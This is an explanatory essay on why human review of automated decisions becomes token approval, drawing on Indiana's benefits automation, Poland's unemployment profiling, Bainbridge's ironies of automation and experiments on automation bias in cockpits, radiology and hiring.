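# Automating decisions without redesigning human review: legal liability and operational fragility

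## What happens to the checking role when a task is automated

Public agencies and companies use software to make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether a family qualifies for food assistance, whether a bank grants a loan, and which applicants get a job interview. An automated decision is an outcome for a person or a business process that software determines, with or without artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both programs that follow fixed rules and models trained on data. With decision support, software scores a case or recommends an outcome and a person officially decides. The EDPS observes that if the person accepts a recommendation because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

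Organisations that automate a task often keep a person, the reviewer, to check the output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who changes or rejects an output overrides it. Human oversight is the larger arrangement around the reviewer, including the tools, time and authority to step in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, and note that several people often share this work. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report and an engineer who watches for declining accuracy over thousands of scans both take part in oversight.

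Token review is human approval that has no real influence on the outcome. An organisation can end up with it without acting in bad faith, by automating a task, leaving the checker's job description unchanged and assuming that the checking will continue.

### One benefits application, before and after

In 2006 Indiana's governor announced a contract with a group of companies led by IBM and Affiliated Computer Services to modernise how the state decided who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash assistance. Until then, according to *State of Indiana*, a case study IBM published in 2008 to promote the project, people applied in person at one of 107 local offices and dealt with their own caseworker. The new system ran from four service centres, with phone and web access and a shared store of scanned documents. Some 1,500 state workers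 moved across to operate it, and their work changed.

At intake, a missing document used to mean a second appointment. IBM presented this as a defect, and for the applicant it was certainly a nuisance. It also meant that somebody had looked at the file, seen the gap and asked. Under the new arrangement applicants faxed their papers to a processing centre in the town of Marion. If one page among dozens came through too dark to read, or went into the wrong file, the agency denied the application, as The Nation reported in *Want to Cut Welfare?*

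Assessment changed even more. A computerised queue gave each task to any free worker, so no single worker saw an applicant's whole situation. To notice that a family's income record contradicts everything else it has submitted, a worker has to know the rest of the file. Workers also lost the authority to act on their own initiative to help applicants prove their eligibility.

The decision could then depend on whether the applicant met a deadline. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), a caseworker interviewed the applicant at a time set by the computer. The applicant received a standard form with ticks against the categories of document to send in, and the agency denied the claim if the papers did not all arrive in time. Some interviewers wrote in the margin which papers they actually needed. The denial notice gave only a code and a stock phrase such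 as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", so applicants who wanted to appeal had to guess what to contest. Jamie Andree of Indiana Legal Services told The Nation that an applicant might win after a year, but that most people stop getting medical care while they wait.

It was also easier to catch a fault that affected many cases at once when each caseworker had their own clients. A caseworker whose clients all lose their papers in the same week has reason to suspect the mailroom and hold all their cases back. When the same losses are spread over a queue, each worker sees one incomplete file. In Indiana, advocates outside the agency were the ones who gave the vanishing faxes a name, "the black hole in Marion".

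Job descriptions are a poor guide to this kind of work. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) used computational text analysis to study child-welfare staff's case notes. The official job descriptions required caseworkers to complete paperwork for the courts, but the notes showed that they also went to court with parents to help them through the proceedings. A designer who works from the job description will automate the paperwork without learning that caseworkers provide this help.

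The old process had faults too. IBM put its error rates at 15 percent for food stamps, 25 percent for cash assistance and 30 percent for Medicaid. The Nation cites a state figure of only 5.3 percent of food-stamp money misspent in 2005, but the two sources may well measure different things, and IBM had a product to sell. Until the 1960s, white caseworkers also used their discretion under "suitable home" rules to keep African-American families off the rolls. IBM listed among the benefits of its redesign that it had "eliminated the need for one-on-one caseworker/client relationships". It counted the relationship as a cost and gave no sign of having asked what checks went with it. By 2009 denials were up 54 percent on the previous three years, but a recession was under way, so the rise can't be attributed to the redesign alone.

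### Where the reviewer stands

If the agency had wanted to restore a human check, it could have chosen among several quite different jobs for the reviewer. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a reviewer who must approve each decision before it takes effect to a gate, and a reviewer who monitors decisions and can stop them to a switch. They argue that moving from approval to a time-limited veto changes the reviewer's role in kind, whereas an older, influential scale of automation levels treats it as one more step towards full automation. If the reviewer is off sick, a process that requires approval halts, but one that relies on a veto continues unmonitored.

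Review after a complaint comes later still, when the decision has already taken effect, and the reviewer sees only the cases of people who knew enough to object. Periodic inspection of logs is also retrospective, and Baum and Laux point out that it corrects the system's future behaviour but leaves past decisions unchanged. If the agency holds a batch of decisions until someone has looked through it, that still counts as review beforehand, however long it takes, because the decisions have not yet taken effect.

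Baum and Laux resist ranking the gate as the safest of these. A person who must click "approve" on every case without judging any of them is a working part of the process, not an overseer of it. Someone outside the process, with preparation and real power to intervene, may protect people better, but must stay alert without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) examine how much a person's answer can change what the machine produces. They use a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the reply. Here the outside source is the reviewer. A question counts as real only if different replies could lead to different outputs, and the ability to stop the program does not count on its own.

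Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver sees one route, which she can take or ignore, and has no real question to answer. In an endpoint action, she answers one question at the end, choosing between the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable route. In involved interaction, the number of questions isn't fixed. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, then answers questions about when and with whom, and the program may finish by suggesting the train or a different day.

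Under trivial monitoring, the program computes a total function, so it has an answer for every input whatever the person thinks. An endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into one question and the person's reply is the output. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program may consult the person repeatedly and use each reply in the next step. A fixed list of questions falls in between, because a programmer could combine them into one large choice at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions would become a single choice among 2²⁰ options, a little over a million, which is mathematically equivalent but which no reviewer could use.

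In a benefits office, a worker who can only release or hold a denial is doing trivial monitoring. A worker who reads the prepared file and decides whether to grant the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence is performing an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software would consult the worker about an illegible payslip, then about the gap in employment that the payslip revealed.

In Baum and Laux's terms, a compulsory sign-off is a gate because no output takes effect without it. Chiodo and colleagues class the same sign-off as trivial monitoring if the signer can only let the output through or block it. Both terms can apply at once because a process can require a person's approval even when that person contributes nothing to its content.

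Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where feasible, because it gives people more chances to add what they know and spot trouble early. Their argument is structural and doesn't rest on measurements of reviewers at work. They acknowledge that long exchanges tire people and can make the record too unclear to show whose contribution caused an error. It is also hard to tell from outside which type of human involvement an organisation has, because a program may ask its reviewer pointless questions, or ask a good one and ignore the reply. They advise against "bolting-on" a human to an existing workflow.

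### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why human checkers struggle when a task is automated without redesigning their role. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators in process plants, where computers were taking over control that people had exercised by hand. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate, and little thought may have gone into supporting them.

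After a task is automated, the operator must still check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades without use, and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and faces a process that has probably gone wrong in an unusual way.

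Monitoring an automated task is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers who approve long runs of near-identical forms face the same problem.

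A company that automates a task because the computer does it better than the operator then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing it well. The computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so a person cannot retrace its reasoning as it runs and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to accept or reject the computer's. Bainbridge calls this checking role an impossible task. Few budgets reflect her further conclusion that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

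Not all of this argument applies to offices as it does to control rooms. The last premise holds only where the machine is better at what the reviewer has to judge. That may not be true, because organisations also automate to save money; Indiana expected to save $380 million over ten years. A caseworker may know something that never reached the software, and recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing the right one. Bainbridge ends by remarking that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The argument therefore leaves room for useful review, but it shows that checking depends on independent information, practice and time, which automation tends to take away unless somebody deliberately restores them. Production targets and the fear of contradicting the system make checking harder still.

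Recent papers describe the same pattern in generative AI. Experiments and early adopters suggest that office work is moving from producing content to verifying it, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), though the paper does not present this as a fact about the whole labour market. The first automated plants Bainbridge wrote about could draw on former manual operators, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who delegate a task to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, may never acquire the expertise to take it back. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that a user can keep approving an agent's actions while giving only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement.

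### Liability and fragility

Indiana shows both the operational and the legal trouble that follow. The operation failed first, and the state ended its ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM in under three years. The Indiana Office of Court Services' digest of the ruling, *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), records that IBM had consistently missed some of its timeliness targets. The Indiana Supreme Court held that IBM had materially breached the contract and that neither the recession nor natural disasters excused the breach, but it also upheld about $49.5 million in fees owed to the company.

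The state was also held liable. In the applicants' case, the court found the denial notices unconstitutional. Giving people information from which they might deduce the reason for a denial "is no process at all", according to wording reproduced in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The same ruling allowed the agency to deny food stamps to applicants who failed to cooperate and did not require the state to bring back caseworkers, even for a disabled applicant who needed help. Neither judgment depended on what a reviewer did or failed to do.

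The operational and legal failures have a common cause. An operation needs someone who will notice a bad batch and can keep the work going by other means when the software is wrong. In many settings, someone is also legally expected to have considered the individual case and to be able to explain or correct the result. Under data protection law, it even matters whether a person took any real part in the decision. Both roles require information, time and authority, so a redesign that removes these weakens both, even if the organisation chart still shows a reviewer. Gaube and colleagues describe people in that position as having the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm. When an error surfaces, the file still shows that one of them approved it.

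## Why reviewers come to approve almost everything

A diligent reviewer can end up approving nearly everything without being told to. Suppose an insurer's claims office handles 1,000 claims a day, and a trained person takes 12 minutes to settle one. That is 12,000 minutes of work a day, so if each person works 420 minutes, the office needs about 29 people. The insurer then buys software that settles every claim and keeps five people to review the results. Each reviewer now has 200 claims a day and 2.1 minutes for each.

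Reviewers used to spend 12 minutes on a claim, reading the policy, opening the photographs and invoices, and sometimes phoning the claimant. With an average of 2.1 minutes per claim, a reviewer can do a little of this for every claim or all of it for a few. At the old pace, each of the five reviewers would get through 35 claims, leaving 825 of the 1,000 unread. Checking a decision may well be quicker than making one from scratch, but even at six minutes a claim they would cover only 350.

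People who face such a pile often try to check all of it anyway. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses. The workshops were small, with four groups of three, and recorded what the task was like rather than how many errors people caught. One of the participants' main requests was a clear description of their job. A claims reviewer with the old job description, "assess each claim", has been told what the job is but no longer has time to do it.

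A manager also cannot use the system's accuracy alone to work out how many reviewers to keep. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems that differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To bring both to 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. In the claims office, that difference would mean 96 more claims to review a day, or nearly three more people at 12 minutes a claim.

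### Two errors in two hundred

If the software is wrong in 1 percent of claims, each reviewer sees about two errors a day among 198 correct outputs, or one every three and a half hours. Attention fades over such stretches, as Bainbridge described in control rooms. The rarity of errors also makes even an alert reviewer's suspicions less likely to be correct.

A warning sign, such as an invoice dated before the accident, might appear in 60 percent of wrongly settled claims and 5 percent of correctly settled ones. If half of all claims were wrong, a claim with this sign would be wrong 92 percent of the time. In the claims office, where far fewer claims are wrong, the reviewer sees the sign on about ten correct claims a day and one wrong one. Following up all eleven takes more than two hours, nearly a third of the working day, and finds one error. A reviewer who learns from experience will start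 approving such claims, and most of those approvals will be correct.

Psychologists have measured something similar in visual search, and call it the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the classic result that when experimenters cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, people went from missing 7 percent of targets to missing 30 percent. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of targets well below 1 percent in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and reports that even trained professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, show it.

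One exception, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Claims files also differ from X-rays, so we can't assume that reviewers miss 30 percent of wrong settlements. A missing signature may stand out however rare it is, but a misapplied policy exclusion probably won't.

Adding a second reviewer may not help, because two people who have worked through the same queue may share the same tendency to approve. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10 percent of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students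 did worse than one student alone. The vote did help at less extreme rates. If each person is right with probability *p*, and they judge independently, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Voting therefore reduces random errors but makes the group more likely to be wrong when most people make the same mistake. In the claims office, a second signature on every claim would also halve the time for each check, to about one minute.

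Better software makes it harder for reviewers to catch the remaining errors, as Bainbridge warned. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, a reviewer who checks 1,000 decisions in a five-day week sees one error on average, unless someone adds known errors to the queue.

### What the reviewer can see and change

A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs and its answer can confirm that the answer follows from the inputs but, even with more time, cannot tell whether the inputs describe what happened. If the software has misread a repair bill, the reviewer cannot spot the wrong figure without seeing the bill.

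Some outputs are also hard to judge even with the documents at hand. The EDPS points out that people reviewing credit scores or job performance ratings often have no natural baseline for comparison. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows a person driving, but few people can tell from a loan applicant's file that the score should have been 640 rather than 590.

A reviewer who finds an error needs the authority to act on it. An override button isn't enough, because many organisations give no guidance on when to use it, and reviewers may not know whether their managers want them to. Other reviewers have no way to override the system. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm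 was applied.

### Blame and targets

The software's decision on the claim with the suspicious invoice has roughly a one in nine chance of being wrong. The reviewer can approve it with one click and no explanation, but to override it they must write an explanation, which the software stores under their name. If the software was right, as it usually will be, the override is a mistake that can be traced to the reviewer. A wrong approval may never come to light, because the claimant has to notice and complain, and even then the reviewer can blame the software. The EDPS reports that people hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Even a reviewer who cares equally about wrong refusals and wrong payments will therefore lean towards approving whatever the software produced.

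That protection holds in individual cases, but it can fail once a pattern of errors becomes public and people look for someone to blame. The EDPS compares blaming reviewers with the label "pilot error", which can hide poor training, bad procedures or a badly designed cockpit, and warns against treating reviewers as scapegoats. Meanwhile, the organisation can point to its reviewers as proof that it took care. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *Humanwashing*. They use the term, modelled on "greenwashing", to describe using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does.

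Production targets also encourage reviewers to approve claims. A supervisor can count the claims a reviewer closes, but cannot count the errors the reviewer prevents without knowing how many there were. If a reviewer spends 12 minutes on a doubtful claim and finds it correct, the office's figures show only that the reviewer is nearly five claims behind. Targets can therefore discourage overrides without mentioning them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets rewarded staff more for the number of debt notices than for their accuracy.

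### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Most of these pressures came together in Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 every public employment office had to use a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the program took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and women received one point for their sex. A high total meant low "employability". More than 22 points put a person in the second profile, and more than 59 in the third.

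The third profile covered around 30 percent of the unemployed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, and excluded them from the regular training, job placement and subsidy programmes. The alternatives open to them hardly existed in practice, although they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. They had no procedure for appealing against the profile, and some did not know which one they had. The main safeguard was therefore the counsellor, who could change the software's result.

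Counsellors rarely changed the profiles the program assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports an early ministry figure of 0.58 percent of profiles changed. Over the life of the system, corrections stayed below 4 percent. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Since about half of them knew how to override the program and had disagreed with it at some point, ignorance of the option can't explain much of the low rate.

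Workload partly explains why reviewers approve almost everything. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. One understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which would fill a counsellor's whole day and leave no time to reconsider a decision.

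An override took extra time because the counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it registered all changes of profile, and the ministry could inspect them. AlgorithmWatch found that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Counsellors also had little training or guidance on when an override was appropriate, and the program presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess.

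*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. In official evaluations, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Excessive trust in the machine is therefore a poor explanation for the counsellors' reluctance. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on them into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the workload, the warnings and the managers' attitudes all affected the same people at once.

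Some counsellors also disagreed less openly. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, which included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors could also decide how to phrase a question, or whether to ask it at all. The interviewee could not see which answers the counsellor ticked, and so could not correct them.

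These workarounds put human judgement back into the process, but in a place where nobody could review it. An override came with a written reason, whereas a counsellor who adjusted the answers left a file in which they appeared to agree with the program's result, based on facts the counsellor had made up. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used.

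### What a low override rate can mean

Organisations often have only one figure on their reviewers' work, the override rate. It depends on three things: the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of those errors that reviewers catch (*d*), and the share of correct outputs that reviewers change by mistake (*f*). The override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. An organisation that knows only the total cannot work out the parts. Three claims offices, each with 1,000 claims a day, could report the same rate:

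| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed by mistake | Override rate | Errors approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate software, careful reviewers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 95 |
| Better software, confused reviewers | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 10 |

The same difficulty arises with real figures. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS observes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask people who use such systems how often they override or follow them. The answers would be better than no data, but they would not distinguish between the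 three offices in the table.

Agreement with a score doesn't prove that the reviewer relied on it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they departed from a score, they explained that the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and to particular risk factors. A caseworker who ignored a middling score but happened to reach the same conclusion would still be counted as agreeing with it. These caseworkers also had time to discuss their cases, unlike a reviewer who has two minutes for each case and a queue waiting.

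To tell the offices apart, somebody has to check the approved cases independently. A person who hasn't seen the software's answer could decide a random sample of them again from the original documents. In a sample of 100 approved claims, this checker would expect to find no errors from the first office and nine or ten from the second. The third office's errors are harder to detect because only about 1 percent of its approvals are wrong. A sample of 100 would miss them all about one time in three, but a sample of 300, gathered over several weeks, would do so only about one time in twenty.

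Even this works only where a right answer exists. A second person can establish whether a policy covered a burst pipe, but in Poland the questionnaire's designers had partly decided what "employability" meant. A second counsellor using the same questionnaire could have confirmed only that the first had filled it in the same way. Waiting to see who found work would not have settled the matter either, because the profile determined who got help.

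Without such a check, managers can easily interpret the agreement rate in the most favorable way. In the second office, they see that reviewers agree with the software 99.5 percent of the time, conclude that the office needs fewer than five reviewers, and keep three. Each remaining reviewer now has 333 claims a day and less than 1.3 minutes per claim, so next year's agreement rate will probably be even higher.

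## What experiments show about people checking machine output

Experiments can measure how many machine errors reviewers miss because researchers choose in advance which outputs will be wrong. Managers can't tell this from override rates alone. Since the 1990s, researchers have used this method to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less carefully for evidence against it. An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong output despite contrary evidence. For example, a claims reviewer might approve a refusal that the policy document contradicts. If a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, such as a forged invoice that a fraud filter let through, that is an error of omission.

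### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and two colleagues published the classic experiment in 1999. A 2000 Aviation Today article, *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer*, called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never would.

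The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Skitka reported in *Automation*, an account of the research for NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

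Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events with it and 83.68 without it, because it helped them with the many events it announced correctly. Someone who looked only at the total could reasonably call the aid a success, but would miss that the students did much worse on the events where the aid failed.

Too much trust in the aid doesn't explain these errors, because the students who used it estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Some drop in vigilance is reasonable. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent and a filter catches 95 percent of those, only about one in 1,000 of the claims it lets through is fraudulent, so a reviewer has little reason to study each one closely.

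In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some remedies that organisations often use. Adding a second crew member to help with the monitoring made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, made no difference either. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

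Professional pilots made similar errors. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system gave a false alert of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, according to Aviation Today. If an organisation asks its reviewers how they check machine output, they may therefore sincerely describe checks they don't do.

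### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical imaging has since become the main setting for these experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and classify each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

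Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 percent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones, so experience gave only partial protection. These figures don't show how the radiologists performed without suggestions, so the drops combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

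*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on physicians who use AI, describes an eye-tracking study that measured errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

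Neither result shows whether the software does more good than harm. To judge that, researchers need to know what each person would have decided alone, which one experiment on knee scans recorded. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, 14 days apart. The researchers randomly assigned which clinicians started with the AI.

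The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it. In 8,000 pairs of readings, its advice led them to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and to abandon 132 right ones for wrong ones. Those 132 errors, which the researchers attributed to automation bias, made up 45.5 percent of all the mistakes clinicians made with the AI. That share is large partly because the AI reduced the total number of mistakes from roughly 1,000 to 290.

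On the scans that the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right about 77 percent of the time alone and 67 percent with its advice. Their accuracy fell, but much less than in the mammography experiment. The AI was wrong on about 9 percent of the knee scans, compared with 30 percent of the later mammograms, and it displayed a confidence level for each diagnosis. The researchers had also told the clinicians not to rely on it completely. Since the tasks differed too, it is impossible to say which of these differences mattered most.

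Twenty of the clinicians gave interviews afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One said its mistakes were obvious. The average time per scan had dropped from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds, although the most specialised clinicians hardly sped up.

The harm was concentrated in scans on which the AI was unsure. At some of those confidence levels, clinicians did worse with its advice than without it. The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis where it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them would reduce automation bias by 41.7 percent. They calculated this from existing readings, so the approach still needs a trial with new clinicians and scans.

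### Hiring and lending

Office decisions have attracted much less research. In the largest experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had added well or repaid generously.

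One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The third received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. For each applicant, the screen showed how every characteristic had contributed to the overall grade.

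The professionals followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They earned no more than the group without AI, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

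Yet even this limited reliance changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women somewhat. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system professionals discriminated against both women and Italian applicants. A small influence in the same direction, repeated over many decisions, can alter the overall result even when reviewers often depart from the recommendations. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove good oversight either, since these professionals overrode both systems freely but did not single out the discriminatory recommendations.

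The paper's conclusion describes people overriding the fair system to pick candidates they liked, but in its statistical analysis, personal preferences had no more influence with either system than without one. The fair system neither increased people's prejudices nor removed them. In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

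### Explanations and training

Experiments provide weak evidence that explanations help reviewers catch wrong outputs. Explanations should help if reviewers accept these outputs because they can't see how the software reached them. The EDPS recommends that systems give a clear rationale and a confidence score so that the operator can judge whether an output is sound.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. In some cases the clinicians also saw a machine-learning model's recommendation, with one of several forms of explanation. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy. In a letter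 responding to the study, *When is accuracy off-target?* (2021), McCradden took the experiment as a sign that explainability may not meet the expectations set out in ethical guidelines.

Explanations could even make matters worse, because a plausible reason for a wrong prediction gives the reviewer another ground for accepting it. Sánchez points out that many common methods construct a reason after the model has made its prediction. That reason only approximates the model's calculation, and two methods can give contradictory reasons for the same prediction. There is evidence that explanations raise trust without helping people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, which Sánchez rates as a preliminary signal.

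A faithful explanation can also fail to reveal an error. If software misreads a repair bill and refuses the claim mainly because of the repair cost, its explanation may accurately cite that cost, but the reviewer still needs the bill to spot the mistake.

In one experiment with medical images, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7 percent when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hiring experiment is perhaps even more discouraging. The explanation showed professionals that an applicant had gained points for being a man, yet they gave the grade as much weight as one from the fair system.

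There is some evidence on the other side. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports this benefit from an experiment in which only four radiologists, all from one institute, classified 200 images of breast lesions as benign or malignant. The image itself contained the evidence they needed to check an explanation, whereas a bank clerk given an explanation of a credit score may not have such evidence.

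Training has a mixed record too. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias. Sánchez reviews a recent randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half received large language model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the physicians who received the unaltered suggestions. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because every participant had taken it.

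The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether experimenters attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. Part of the problem may therefore be that people tend to rely on advice when they are unsure, whatever its source. If so, telling reviewers to be more sceptical of computers will help less than giving them the means to find the answer themselves.

### When people and machines do better together

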